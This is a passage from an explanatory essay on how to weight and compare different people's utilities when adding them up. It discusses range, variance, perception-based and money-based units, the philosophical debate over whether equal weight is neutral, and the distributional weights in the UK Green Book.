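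- **Separability.** The rate between Ana and Ben depends only on their own preferences. This excludes giving someone extra weight because their views are unusual, as a planner might do to protect minorities.
- **Invariance.** The rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning those that each person finds equivalent to some lottery over the rest. Together with separability, this excludes giving someone less weight for having bad taste.
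- **Anonymity.** The planner treats people symmetrically.

The invariance axiom is related to Arrow's condition but much weaker. A redundant option cannot affect a person's range, because it always lies between that person's best and worst options. W did change Ben's range, because it was better for him than anything else on the list. The variance rule violates the axiom because every option affects the standard deviation. Börgers and Choo assume at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They present their axioms as describing how a planner chooses, and leave open whether anyone ought to choose that way.

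In *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) make an ethical argument that requires only one set of preferences. They start from Harsanyi's theorem, which yields positive but not necessarily equal weights, and add a condition they call impartiality. If two people disagree about which of two lotteries is better, their preferences are equally strong, and everyone else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent too.

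They measure the strength of Ana's preference between two lotteries by the difference between the lotteries' values on her range scale. If one lottery is worth 0.7 to her and the other 0.4, the strength of her preference is 0.3.

The proof that the weights are equal takes four steps. Suppose only Ana has a preference between two lotteries, with a strength of 0.4, and only Ben has a preference between two others, with a strength of 0.2.

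1. Replace Ana's better lottery with an even chance of her better or her worse one. Her preference now has a strength of 0.2, the same as Ben's.
2. Consider a coin toss that leads to Ana's better lottery on heads and Ben's worse lottery on tails. Compare it with a toss that leads to Ana's worse lottery on heads and Ben's better lottery on tails. Ana prefers the first toss with a strength of 0.1, Ben prefers the second with a strength of 0.1, and nobody else minds.
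3. By impartiality, the two tosses are equally good.
4. By Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks them by a weighted sum, so 0.1·w_A = 0.1·w_B and the weights are equal.

The proof requires the same diversity of preferences that makes Harsanyi's weights unique. Where it applies, it is a reply to Mongin's view that we can derive equal weights only by comparing how society would rank options under different combinations of preferences.

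However, the steps would also work if we measured strength in some other unit of vNM utility. Someone who measured it in standard deviations could accept the same condition, word for word, and conclude that utilities divided by standard deviations deserve equal weight. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, adding utilities in the two units produces different winners. So impartiality implies equal weights only after someone has decided which preferences are equally strong.

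Karni and Weymark describe their measure of strength as a normative judgement and accept that it builds in the equal-capacity assumption, which they, like Robbins, treat as an ethical one. They offer some reasons for the measure, such as its simplicity, but call all of them contentious. If there were an independent fact about how much each person gains, the range sum would almost certainly differ from total well-being. They reply that a sum of true gains may also be unattractive, because it would depend on people's differing capacities. Their answer to the objection about Ben's mild preference is therefore that society should ignore how much he really cares. They also concede that adding an option can reverse the ranking, which they find arguably unsatisfactory, and they do not claim to have a compelling case for using the rule.

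### The variance rule

Sen doubted that the range rule was especially fair, because other rules are just as symmetrical. For example, one could set everyone's worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. The case for the variance rule, made in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, is partly a reply to this worry. The paper is mainly about how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the candidates, a problem with the same structure as weighing people. Its test is a principle of "equal say", which requires theories held with equal confidence to have equal influence on decisions.

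Sen's alternative fails the test because it fixes the distance between a person's worst option and their average. It therefore treats someone with a few terrible options differently from someone with a few wonderful ones, even if their utilities are mirror images.

The range rule passes that comparison but fails another. Suppose there are ten options. Dev thinks five are perfect and five are worthless, so his utilities are all 1 or 0. Ella puts one option at 1, one at 0, four at 0.55 and four at 0.45. Most choices that divide them will be between options in the middle of Ella's scale, where she has at most 0.1 at stake and Dev has 1. The range rule therefore gives Dev ten times her influence in these choices. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Dev and about 0.23 for Ella, reduces the ratio to about 4.6.

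In the paper's own example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. On the range scale, her lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first, so she must tell the truth.

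Two other measures of spread, the average distance from the median option and the average distance between two options, do about as well in these cases. With three equally weighted options, both are always proportional to the range, so they would select Y in the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe. The argument for preferring the variance is mathematical. The paper defines "equal say" precisely in two ways, and only the variance rule follows from both under assumptions that its authors find reasonable, though they call the conclusion tentative.

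The variance rule favours people who give most options similar utilities and a few options very different ones. It is also more sensitive than the range rule to the list of options, because it depends on how many options of each kind are listed. Suppose the builder lists two versions of X, and each person finds them equally good. The sums under the range rule stay the same, but the standard deviations become 0.415 for Ana, 0.433 for Ben and 0.406 for Chloe, and Y now beats both versions of X by 4.77 to 4.63. To apply the variance rule, a builder must decide how much each option counts in the average, and there is no neutral way to divide the possibilities into options.

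Exaggeration is less rewarding than under the range rule, because moving scores to the extremes usually raises a person's standard deviation and so shrinks all of their utilities. It can still help the person who exaggerates. If Chloe claims that X is as bad as Z, her standard deviation rises from 0.450 to 0.471, which lowers Y's total by about 0.1. But X loses all 2.0 that it got from her, so Y wins.

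Some of the problems with lists come from rescaling for every decision. When there are only two options, the range and variance rules both give everyone the same gap between them, so the sum reduces to a majority vote. Majority votes can produce cycles. If three people rank K, L and M in the orders KLM, LMK and MKL, then K beats L, L beats M and M beats K, each by two to one. The paper proves that every rule of this type can produce cycles when it uses only the options at hand. It recommends calculating the spread once, across all the decisions that might arise, with each option weighted by its prior probability. A person can then have more at stake in some decisions than in others. The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that we rarely know how an option compares with everything else that might be on offer.

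### Just-noticeable differences

A builder can avoid lists altogether by measuring utility in steps that people can just perceive. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed this unit in 1881. It relies on the fact that people cannot detect very small differences. Luce gave the example of a cup of coffee with no sugar and a cup with a single grain. A person can't tell them apart, nor can she tell one grain from two, but she can certainly tell none from a spoonful. If δ is her threshold, she prefers x to y only when

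u(x) − u(y) > δ

and counting thresholds between two options shows how far apart they are for her. Psychologists usually set the threshold at the smallest difference that someone detects 75% of the time, so the unit is closely related to choice noise.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a sum of u_i/δ_i from a condition they call consistency. They assume that people care about their own goods and that society, like its members, has a threshold. If only one person's goods change, society must prefer the change exactly when that person does. So if Ana can only just notice a change to her goods, society can only just notice it too, and the same is true for Ben. Each person's threshold is therefore worth the same amount to society. Ng had derived a similar sum in 1975 from the principle that society should prefer a change if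 half the population notices and likes it and the other half can't tell the difference.

The unit fits some common judgements about need. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a disabled person may notice every 100 metres between a parking space and a door, while someone else would not, and that $100 makes fewer noticeable differences to a rich person than to a poor one. In general, the rule favours people who make fine distinctions. Suppose that on the range scale Ana's threshold is 0.05 and everyone else's is 0.1. Ana's utilities become 20, 0 and 10, and X beats Y by 29 to 20. If Ben has the lower threshold instead, Y wins by 30 to 19.

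But how finely people distinguish between outcomes doesn't show how much they care about them. A wine taster may detect a dozen grades between two bottles and be happy with either, while a patient who distinguishes only "bearable" from "unbearable" pain may care enormously about which it is. The rule gives the taster twelve units and the patient one. Fleurbaey and Zuber doubt that we can compare people's perceptions in this way at all. The rule also assumes that a person's threshold is the same everywhere on the scale. This need not be true if the builder uses vNM utilities, because that scale is built from preferences over lotteries.

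Consistency does not require society to ignore changes that nobody notices. Argenziano and Gilboa consider a scheme in which everyone gives one cent to the same person, who becomes rich while no donor notices the loss. Consistency doesn't imply that society should favor the scheme, because it applies only when everyone else's goods stay exactly the same. In the sum, each donor's loss counts as a small fraction of a threshold, and enough of these fractions can outweigh the gain.

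### Money

Dividing a small gain in a person's utility by λ_i, the utility to them of an extra pound, gives the amount they would pay for it. Economists add up these amounts in cost–benefit analysis. The amounts do not depend on which options are on the list, and prices provide evidence about them. Exaggeration is expensive if people have to pay what they say an option is worth to them, but costs nothing in a survey.

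The obvious objection is that the rule favours the rich. If a pound matters less to people the more they have, as Pigou assumed, then λ_i is small for a rich person, and dividing by it makes their utilities large. Suppose an extra pound is worth 0.01 on the range scale to Ana and Chloe, but 0.001 to Ben, who is rich. If we treat these rates as constant for a rough calculation, Y is worth £1,000 more than X to Ben and £10 more to Chloe, while X is worth £100 more than Y to Ana. Y wins, and it would still win if there were nine people like Ana.

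Measuring gains in money also removes Pigou's utilitarian reason for redistribution. Taking a pound from Ben and giving it to Ana changes the sum by −1 + 1 = 0, but only because the rule counts a pound as the same gain whoever receives it.

### A unit chosen to favour transfers to the poor

Fleurbaey and Zuber turn this reasoning around. They decide which transfers should count as improvements and then look for a unit that produces this result. Their condition is that moving money from someone above the poverty line to someone below it, without taking either across the line, never makes things worse. They prove that, if nobody likes risk for its own sake, only one sum of vNM utilities meets this condition and the Pareto condition. It sets

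s_i = u_i′(z)

where z is the poverty line and u_i′(z) is the utility to person i of an extra pound at that level of income. An extra pound then adds 1 to everyone's utility at the poverty line. For anyone who dislikes risk, each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so a pound adds more than 1 below the line and less than 1 above it.

Suppose Ana dislikes risk and has a vNM utility of √c for an income of c. Ben is indifferent to risk and his utility is c. Incomes can range from 0 to 400 and the poverty line is 144. Ana has 121 and Ben has 300.

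On the range scale, Ana's utility is √c/20, so an extra pound adds 1/(40√121) ≈ 0.0023. Ben's is c/400, so an extra pound adds 0.0025. Under the range rule, money should therefore go from Ana, who is poor, to Ben. With Fleurbaey and Zuber's unit, an extra pound adds √(144/121) ≈ 1.09 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so money should go from Ben to Ana.

The rule gives cautious people priority when they are poor, but the lowest priority when they are not. If Ana had 225 and Ben had 400, an extra pound would add 0.8 to the sum if it went to Ana and 1 if it went to Ben, so a transfer from Ben to Ana would lower the sum even though he is richer. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that if two people's attitudes to risk differ, no rule can both satisfy the Pareto condition for lotteries and approve every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one.

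They also compare how the two rules would divide a fixed amount of income. With their unit, nobody falls below the poverty line if there is enough for everyone to reach it, and nobody rises above it if there isn't. The range rule doesn't guarantee this, and for some combinations of preferences it gives nearly everything to one person.

This guarantee depends on where the line is. If we lower it from 144 to 64, an extra pound adds only √(64/121) = 0.73 for Ana at 121, and the sum again favours Ben. Fleurbaey and Zuber give a second argument for their unit, based on the idea that a population facing a shared risk is worse off if its members are more averse to risk. In that argument, z is the income at which adding another person to a population already living at that income makes the population neither better nor worse. The builder has to choose this level too, and the choice is plainly ethical.

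### What makes a unit common

All these rules produce numbers that one can add, but that alone doesn't show that the numbers measure everyone in the same unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose a test. They call people's utilities comparable if there is something we can add to any outcome that raises everyone's utility by the same amount. More exactly, there must be a change φ_t, meaning "add t units of this thing", such that

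u_i(φ_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t

for every person i, every outcome x and every t that is feasible. The thing may be an ordinary good, if an extra unit of it always adds 1 to everybody's utility. It may also be a more abstract change, such as an improvement in the odds of a lottery. The definition doesn't claim that people feel equal gains. It says when a planner can consistently treat their utilities as measured on one scale. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who is given comparable utilities and meets the conditions of d'Aspremont and Gevers must rank outcomes by their sum.

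They then show that three well-known rules, usually presented as rivals, are all sums of this kind and differ only in the unit they use. Suppose the options are lotteries over £0, £50 and £100, and everyone prefers more money.

- **Relative utilitarianism** uses the unit "move probability from £0 to £100". Moving one percentage point adds 0.01 to everyone on the range scale.
- **Harsanyi's weighted sum** allows any fixed shift of probability that everyone likes. Suppose £50 has a utility of 0.8 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben on the range scale. If the unit is "move probability from £0 to £50", we divide Ana's utilities by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.4, so Ben gets twice Ana's weight.
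- **The Nash product** multiplies people's utilities together, counting each from the worst prize. Its unit is a proportional increase in the chance of every prize above £0. Raising Ana's chance of £100 from 10% to 20% then exactly balances cutting Ben's from 80% to 40%, since 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.2 × 0.4. Relative utilitarianism would count this as a gain of 0.1 against a loss of 0.4.

When preferences are diverse enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones possible. This answers part of Weymark's complaint that adding vNM utilities, rather than their squares or some other transformation, is arbitrary, because most transformations have no common unit. We still have to choose among the remaining units, which Caradonna and Raines say requires further economic or ethical considerations.

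The match with relative utilitarianism depends on everyone having the same best and worst prizes. Ana, Ben and Chloe do not, and their range-scaled utilities for X, Y and Z fail the test because no shift of probability between the options adds the same amount to all three people's utilities. Ben gains only from Y, while Chloe gains the same from Y plus 0.9 for every unit of probability added to X, so their gains are equal only if X's probability stays the same. Any probability added to Y must then come from Z, which makes Ana lose while Ben and Chloe gain.

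Any shift that all three like can serve as a unit. Taking 70 percentage points of probability from Z and giving 50 to X and 20 to Y raises Ana's utility by 0.15, Ben's by 0.2 and Chloe's by 0.65. If we divide each person's utilities by their own gain, X beats Y by 8.05 to 6.54. Giving 60 points to X and 10 to Y instead raises their utilities by 0.25, 0.1 and 0.64, and dividing by these gains makes Y win by 11.56 to 5.41. Both units pass the test, so the winner depends on which one the builder adopts.

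Money can fail to be a common unit even when everyone uses the same prices. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households, one of which has twice the income of the others and spends most of it on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. They measure each household's utility by the income it would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off. The total loss is 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, which favors taxing the second. But nothing the government could add would raise all three measures equally. The logarithms of the measures do have a common unit, which is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. In that unit, the total losses are 0.65 and 0.88, so the government should tax the first good. The result changes partly because this unit counts a 10% gain equally for rich and poor,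 while the sum of incomes gives the richer household more weight.

Sometimes no common unit exists. If Ana prefers P to Q, Ben prefers Q to P, and the only options are lotteries over P and Q, then every change that helps one of them harms the other. A builder who wants a common unit has to bring in something else that they both want, such as money or time, and that choice determines how much weight each of them gets.

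## Whether equal weight is a neutral choice

A common unit determines how large Ana's gain is compared with Ben's. The builder must then decide how much a unit counts for each person, and utilitarians count it the same for everyone. They often quote the slogan "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". John Stuart Mill attributed it to Bentham in *Utilitarianism* (1861), and added that the greatest-happiness principle has no rational meaning unless equal amounts of different people's happiness count equally.

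The attribution to Bentham is doubtful. David Weinstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Herbert Spencer*, calls it wrong and partly blames Mill. Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, reports that the closest wording in Bentham's works is in a book on legal evidence that the young Mill edited.

The idea is certainly Bentham's, though. In a manuscript from 1789, he wrote that everyone has an equal right to all the happiness their nature is capable of. He found the word "right" obscure, so he restated the point without it, saying that a benevolent being with no personal stake would value equal amounts of happiness equally, whoever had them, and would value a larger amount in proportion to its size.

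Guidi separates two requirements in this passage, anonymity and proportionality. Proportionality means that twice as much happiness counts twice as much. Leximin satisfies anonymity but not proportionality, while an equal-weight sum needs both.

### Spencer's charge and Mill's reply

The British philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *Social Statics* (1851) that utilitarians rely on a moral premise they do not acknowledge. He wrote that they had ridiculed other people's first principles, yet their own amounted to the "astounding assertion, that all men have equal rights to happiness". Liberty Matters' *It's All There in Social Statics* (2014) reprints the passage. Spencer had not seen Bentham's manuscript, which was not published until 1901, and he had read almost no moral philosophy. Liberty Matters' *Did Herbert Spencer Misrepresent Benthamite Utilitarianism?* (2014) quotes his later admission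 that he knew Bentham only as the promoter of the greatest-happiness principle.

Mill replied in a footnote that the principle of utility supposes only that "equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable", whether the same person or different people feel them. He considered this the principle itself rather than a premise behind it, because he took "happiness" and "desirable" to mean the same thing. If the principle presupposed anything, he argued, it was only that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to other measurable quantities.

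Mill was right to reject the word "rights". Suppose one option gives Ana 10 units of happiness and Ben none, and another gives Ana 4 and Ben 5. If Ben had an equal right to happiness, he could object to the first option. Mill's principle gives him no such right and selects the first option because its total is higher, 10 units to 9, even with Ben's 5 units counted at full value.

The appeal to arithmetic is weaker. Someone who counts Ana's happiness double also does arithmetic:

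2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13

Before we can calculate a total, we have to decide whether to add happiness, doubled happiness or the square root of happiness, and we can't make that choice by arithmetic.

The meaning of "desirable" does not settle whether equal weight is neutral either. If a defender of caste says that a noble's happiness is twice as desirable as a servant's, we can understand the claim and reject it. If "happiness" and "desirable" were synonyms, the claim would be a mistake about words, like saying that some bachelors are married. Mill therefore shows that equal weight is part of the utilitarian principle rather than something it presupposes, but equal weight can still be an ethical commitment.

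For Mill, equality applies only after "proper allowance made for kind", because he thought pleasures of the intellect and imagination were better than bodily pleasures, even in smaller amounts. An hour of poetry and an hour of a simple game might therefore count differently even if equally intense. Guidi considers it unsettled whether this is consistent with impartiality. Somebody has to rank the kinds before anyone can say that two amounts are equal, and Mill relied on people with experience of both to do this.

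Spencer later wrote to Mill to complain that he had been called an opponent of utilitarianism, since he too thought happiness was the ultimate end of morality. Mill added a note saying so in the 1863 edition. So Spencer was objecting only to treating the greatest-happiness principle as the foundation of morality when it needed a foundation of its own, not to equal weight.

Henry Sidgwick, who wrote the most systematic defence of classical utilitarianism, took a position closer to Spencer's. He thought that utilitarians needed a further principle to choose between distributions with the same total happiness. Most had adopted "pure equality", and Sidgwick cited Bentham's slogan as its formula. This principle differs from equal weight. An equal-weight sum is the same whether Ana and Ben get 5 each or one gets 10 and the other gets nothing, while a preference for equal distribution favours the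 even split. Elsewhere, Sidgwick used the slogan only to say that each person's happiness counts as much as anyone else's.

Guidi sides with Mill. If everyone has the same capacity for happiness, an equal division of money produces the greatest total, as in Sen's cake example. Equal consideration would then follow from maximising happiness, without a separate rule. However, the total in this argument already has equal weights. Suppose Ana and Ben each get √c units of happiness from an income of c, and a planner has £100 to divide. An equal-weight planner gives each of them £50. A planner who counts Ana double maximises

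2√a + √(100 − a)

and gives her £80. Both planners believe that Ana and Ben have the same capacity, and both are maximising a total. Only the weights differ, so the equal division cannot be what justifies them.

### Equal capacity as a fact or a principle

Bentham's manuscript adds a second assumption, that everyone is capable of the same amount of happiness. Bentham starts from this assumption because we cannot find out how much happiness different people are capable of, and he thought it would be at least as close to the truth as any other general supposition. People differ in which pleasures they feel most strongly, but Guidi takes Bentham to have expected these differences to balance out across all of a person's pleasures.

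The economist Abba Lerner defended this assumption in 1944 without relying on a belief in equality. Suppose that either Ana or Ben gets twice as much happiness from money as the other, but the planner doesn't know which. The best division would give £80 to the more sensitive person and £20 to the other, producing about 22.4 units of happiness. But a planner who guesses has an even chance of getting it wrong and producing only about 17.9. Guessing produces 20.1 on average, while an equal split always produces 21.2. A planner who doesn't know who is more sensitive therefore does better by treating the two as if they had equal capacities, even while knowing that they do not.

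The argument fails once there is evidence about who is more sensitive. A planner who was 90% sure that Ana was more sensitive should give her more than half.

Robbins wanted to keep the assumption despite such evidence. In a 1938 article, he told a story about an official who explained Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with this view but thought that no scientific demonstration could refute it, so he called the assumption ethical. In the same article, quoted by Mises Wire, he described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations that don't treat people as if they were equal are in most cases "morally revolting".

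The Brahmin could have accepted Bentham's slogan by saying that each unit of happiness counts the same, but that he has ten times as many units at stake. In any given circumstances, this view has the same consequences as assuming equal capacities and giving his happiness ten times the weight. Equal weight therefore does little to protect the untouchable unless something also limits what people can claim about capacities. For Robbins that limit was an ethical principle, while Bentham relied mostly on our ignorance of how capacities differ.

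The Austrian-school economist Murray Rothbard objected in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that Robbins's principle makes no sense. He argued that even an ethical assumption needs meaningful terms, that "equal" means nothing without a unit, and that satisfaction has none. This is a good objection to anyone who claims that capacities are equal without saying in what respect. But Robbins could answer by adopting a unit, such as the one in the range rule, and accepting that this choice is ethical too.

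### Treating people as equals

Several philosophers have argued that equal weight expresses a belief in the equality of persons. Sen argues throughout *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) that moral theories all call for equality of something. Utilitarians demand equal weights, while libertarians, who oppose redistributing income, demand equal rights to liberty. Because people differ, equality in one respect produces inequality in others. Equal rights lead to unequal incomes, and equal incomes lead to unequal well-being.

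If Sen is right that most modern theories differ over what to equalise, calling utilitarianism egalitarian distinguishes it from a caste system but not from libertarianism. Bernard Williams, reviewing the book in *Freer than Others*, reports that Sen rejected utility as the measure of "basal equality", the equality a theory treats as most fundamental, and proposed freedom instead. So someone can believe firmly in human equality and still reject equal weights on utility.

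The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people equally (giving each the same share of something) from treating them as equals (showing each the same concern and respect). Suppose a parent has one dose of a drug and two sick children, one dying and the other only uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would give them equal chances, but Dworkin thought it would not show them equal concern. The equal-weight sum is larger if the dying child gets the drug, because that child gains more from it, so maximizing the sum fits Dworkin's ideal in this case.

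Dworkin thought that utilitarianism owes much of its appeal to this ideal but that adding up preferences can violate it. Some of our preferences are about our own lives, and others, which Dworkin called external preferences, are about what other people should get. Suppose a town must choose between building a swimming pool and a theatre. Ten residents swim and would each gain 5 from the pool, while twelve go to plays and would each gain 5 from the theatre. Another four would use neither, but each prefers the pool with a strength of 5 because they admire athletes.

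If we count only what people want for themselves, the theatre wins by 60 to 50. If we add the four admirers, the pool wins by 70 to 60. Dworkin regarded this as double counting, because the swimmers benefit from both their own preferences and other people's preferences about them. The problem is worse if the four oppose the theatre because they despise the people who go there. Every preference still has the same weight, but the theatregoers lose because of their neighbours' contempt.

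A utilitarian can reply that each resident was counted exactly once, and that ignoring the four admirers would give them a weight of zero on this question. Excluding every preference about other people would also exclude a mother's wish for her child to do well. But a builder who accepts this reply has decided that preferences of every kind deserve equal weight, and Dworkin's ideal of equal concern gives a reason to doubt that. Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences, such as envy and malice.

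In 1988, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka asked why a utilitarian would count people equally, and distinguished two readings of the theory. The first starts from the idea that each person matters and has an equal claim to consideration. Giving people's interests equal weight is a way of meeting those claims, and the greatest total utility is merely the result. The second starts from the idea that there should be as much utility as possible. On this reading, people are the places where utility occurs, and counting them equally is a by-product of counting every unit of it.

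Mill's footnote suggests the second reading. Weinstein's notes call this reading of the slogan disturbing because it suggests that only states of happiness have value and that individuals matter as a means to them. Mill also wrote that the slogan gives everyone an equal claim to happiness and to the means of happiness, which is closer to the first reading.

The formula is the same on both readings, so a builder's code does not show which one the builder accepts. Eyal (2014), in *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism*, argues that someone can maximise utility without thinking that the result is the best outcome. He imagines a botanist who could save an obscure plant species, though saving it would benefit nobody. She thinks species diversity is good in itself, so she believes the world will be worse without the plant. She still lets it die because she believes the right action is the one that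 maximises utility. One reason for this view, which Eyal credits to Kymlicka, is that we owe other people equal respect and concern.

The two readings can disagree when the population can change. Suppose Ana and Ben could each have a utility of 10, or could share what they have with three new people so that all five have a utility of 5. The total rises from 20 to 25, which is an improvement if utility matters wherever it occurs. But if we add up utilities to respect people's claims, we don't owe the larger total to anyone, because the three new people have no claims unless they come to exist. Kymlicka thought only this second reading was a credible moral theory. A builder who accepts it makes an egalitarian commitment in Dworkin's sense, while one who starts with the total is committed instead to a view about what is valuable.

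Even on the reading based on persons, we need another step to justify maximizing the sum. Hare thought that equal weight for equal interests was enough, and Harsanyi claimed that only utilitarians avoid unfair discrimination between equally urgent needs. Sen replies that these formulas are ambiguous. Equal treatment might mean caring equally about each person's next unit of gain, or serving each person's interests equally well overall. The two can conflict because people differ. Equal concern means treating everyone's interests alike, and the utilitarian adds that the only thing that counts about an interest is the size of the gain.

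### Arguments that equal weight is neutral

Giving everyone's interests equal weight requires more than avoiding favouritism. Some people who add with equal weights think they have taken no ethical position, and they may say it simply makes no difference whether Ana or Ben gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes formal impartiality, which means only that some feature of people does not influence a choice, from the moral requirement to give everyone's interests equal consideration. A planner who ignores Ana's and Ben's interests and tosses a coin is formally impartial between them but does not meet the moral requirement.

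Mill defined impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case at hand. In *Utilitarianism*, he observed that even in countries with slavery, people admitted in theory that courts should protect a slave's rights as strictly as a master's, although the slave had scarcely any rights. A judge there could apply the law without favouritism and still uphold slavery. Similarly, a rule can give nobles twice the weight of servants without naming any individual, and an official can apply it to everyone in the same way. To reject the rule, we have to make the ethical claim, now widely accepted, that rank is irrelevant to how much someone's happiness matters.

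Sidgwick also argued that equality is the only principle that needs no special justification, because it must be reasonable to treat one person like another if there is no apparent reason to treat them differently. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants unequal weights. The argument is persuasive when the builder knows nothing that distinguishes the people concerned. Usually, however, people have proposed reasons to treat them differently: Ana is worse off, Ben caused the problem, or Ben is the planner's own child. Mill thought a person who gave family and friends no preference over strangers would more likely be blamed than applauded. It may be correct to dismiss all these reasons, but doing so requires an argument.

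The default also depends on the unit. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that on the range scale an extra pound is worth 0.01 to Ana and 0.001 to Ben, who is rich, and that the smallest gain they notice is 0.05 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. Someone who sees no reason to treat them differently could weight them equally in any of three units. The table shows Ben's weight under each choice of unit if Ana's weight is 1.

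| Equal weight on each | Ben's weight per full range | Ben's weight per noticeable gain | Ben's weight per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Noticeable gain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Pound | 10 | 20 | 1 |

Each row has equal weights in one column and unequal weights in the other two, so the builder can make the weights equal only in the unit they choose. The principle "treat people the same unless there is a reason not to" does not determine which row to choose.

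We could also scale people's utilities so that equally important gains get equal numbers, which would make equal weight correct in every case. Broome's reading of Harsanyi's weights has this effect, even for the caste-minded planner. Sen says that this route to utilitarianism meets little resistance "mainly because it says so little".

If utilities instead describe something about people, such as how happy they are, equal weight is a substantive claim. It implies that a unit of happiness matters as much in a miserable life as in a wonderful one, and someone could understand all the facts and still disagree. So equal weight is uncontroversial only if the choice of scale has already settled the ethical question, as it does for Karni and Weymark.

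A further argument is based on what people would choose if they did not know who they were. Harsanyi's impartial observer chooses in this way, but giving the observer an equal chance of being each person is itself an ethical premise. Sen adds that it is very unclear what people would choose in such a situation, and that a prudent choice made in imaginary ignorance may be a poor guide to what is right when we know who everyone is. Supporters of the device can answer that ignorance removes bias, but they hide people's rank, sex and wealth from the chooser because they already think these should make no difference. The device therefore cannot justify the view of equality on which it is based.

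Unequal weights are commitments too, so none of this counts in their favour. A builder who gives Ana a weight of 1.3 has to justify choosing 1.3 over 1.2 or 1.4, while one who uses equal weights on a well-motivated scale has only one principle to defend. Equal weight rules out counting a person's gains for more because of who that person is. People who accept that much equality may still disagree about whether equal outcomes matter.

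### Counting every pound equally

Cost–benefit analysis shows how treating people equally in one unit can favour some of them when measured in another. It counts every pound that people would pay for a policy equally, whoever would pay it, but this gives more weight to the utility of the rich, as we saw when discussing money as a common unit.

Some governments correct for this with distributional weights, which multiply the money value of a gain or loss according to the income of the people affected. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on assessing public spending and regulation, allows analysts to use them. The UK government published this edition in February 2026 and has withdrawn the earlier ones. It gives the weight for a group as

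w = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same income.

The formula follows from two assumptions about utility. The first is that an extra pound is worth k·y^(−1.3) to someone with income y. The second is that k is the same for everyone, which is the equal-capacity assumption that Robbins called ethical. Together they imply that a pound at income y is worth (m/y)^1.3 times as much as a pound at the national median income, m. The weights therefore convert everyone's pounds into pounds at the median income, each of which represents the same amount of utility, so the resulting sum gives equal weight to utility.

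Suppose the national median is £36,000 and a government can fund one of two projects at the same cost. The first is worth £100 million to a group whose median income is £72,000. The second is worth £20 million to a group whose median is £18,000. The weight is 0.5^1.3 ≈ 0.41 for the richer group and 2^1.3 ≈ 2.46 for the poorer one. The table shows the result for this exponent and others.

| Exponent | Value of first project (£ million) | Value of second project (£ million) |
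|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 100 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 40 |
| 1.3 | 40.6 | 49.2 |
| 1.5 | 35.4 | 56.6 |

The first project wins easily without weights, but the second wins with the official exponent of 1.3. If that exponent is correct, a pound is worth about six times as much to the poorer group as to the richer one, so the unweighted sum gives a unit of the richer group's utility about six times the weight of a unit of the poorer group's. Analysts who leave out distributional weights are therefore still weighting people's utility, perhaps without knowing it.

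The ranking of the two projects reverses at an exponent of about 1.16, which is within the range of published estimates. The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, but assumes 1.0 when it compares people now with richer people in the future. At 1.0, the first project would rank higher. The Green Book describes its 1.3 as an estimate based on international evidence, and requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted results side by side. A minister can then see when the decision depends on the weights, but not how it depends on the exponent unless the analyst tests other values.

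Both sides of the debate about these weights present their own method as the unbiased one. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights put everyone's welfare on "a level playing field", because a weighted dollar of impact represents the same welfare whoever receives it. Acland and Greenberg's *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* describes "utility-weights" as a correction for a bias in people's willingness to pay. When the Biden administration adopted weights in 2023, the economist Kip Viscusi objected in *Why Office of Management and Budget's social welfare function is not society's* that they replaced an analysis of efficiency with a programme of redistribution. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025.

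Viscusi's description assumes that counting dollars equally is the neutral starting point, while the Center's assumes that counting welfare equally is. Each approach gives equal weight to every unit of what it counts, so calling one of them unbiased does not settle the dispute.

A better argument for unweighted sums is that governments can redistribute more cheaply through taxes. In the example, the government could fund the first project and transfer £30 million of the gains to the poorer group. The richer group would then gain £70 million and the poorer group £30 million, both more than under the second project. This is a strong reason to ignore weights if the transfer happens and costs little. If it doesn't happen, the poorer group gets nothing, even though the government could have compensated them.

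Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and Marginal Utility*, separates two things that a distributional weight can represent: how much an extra pound improves a person's well-being, and how much society values improving that person's well-being. The Green Book's formula estimates the first and leaves the second equal for everyone. Hammitt argues that there is no objective way to compare well-being between people, and that every method of estimating the first requires strong assumptions. He concludes that someone has to choose the weights by judgement.

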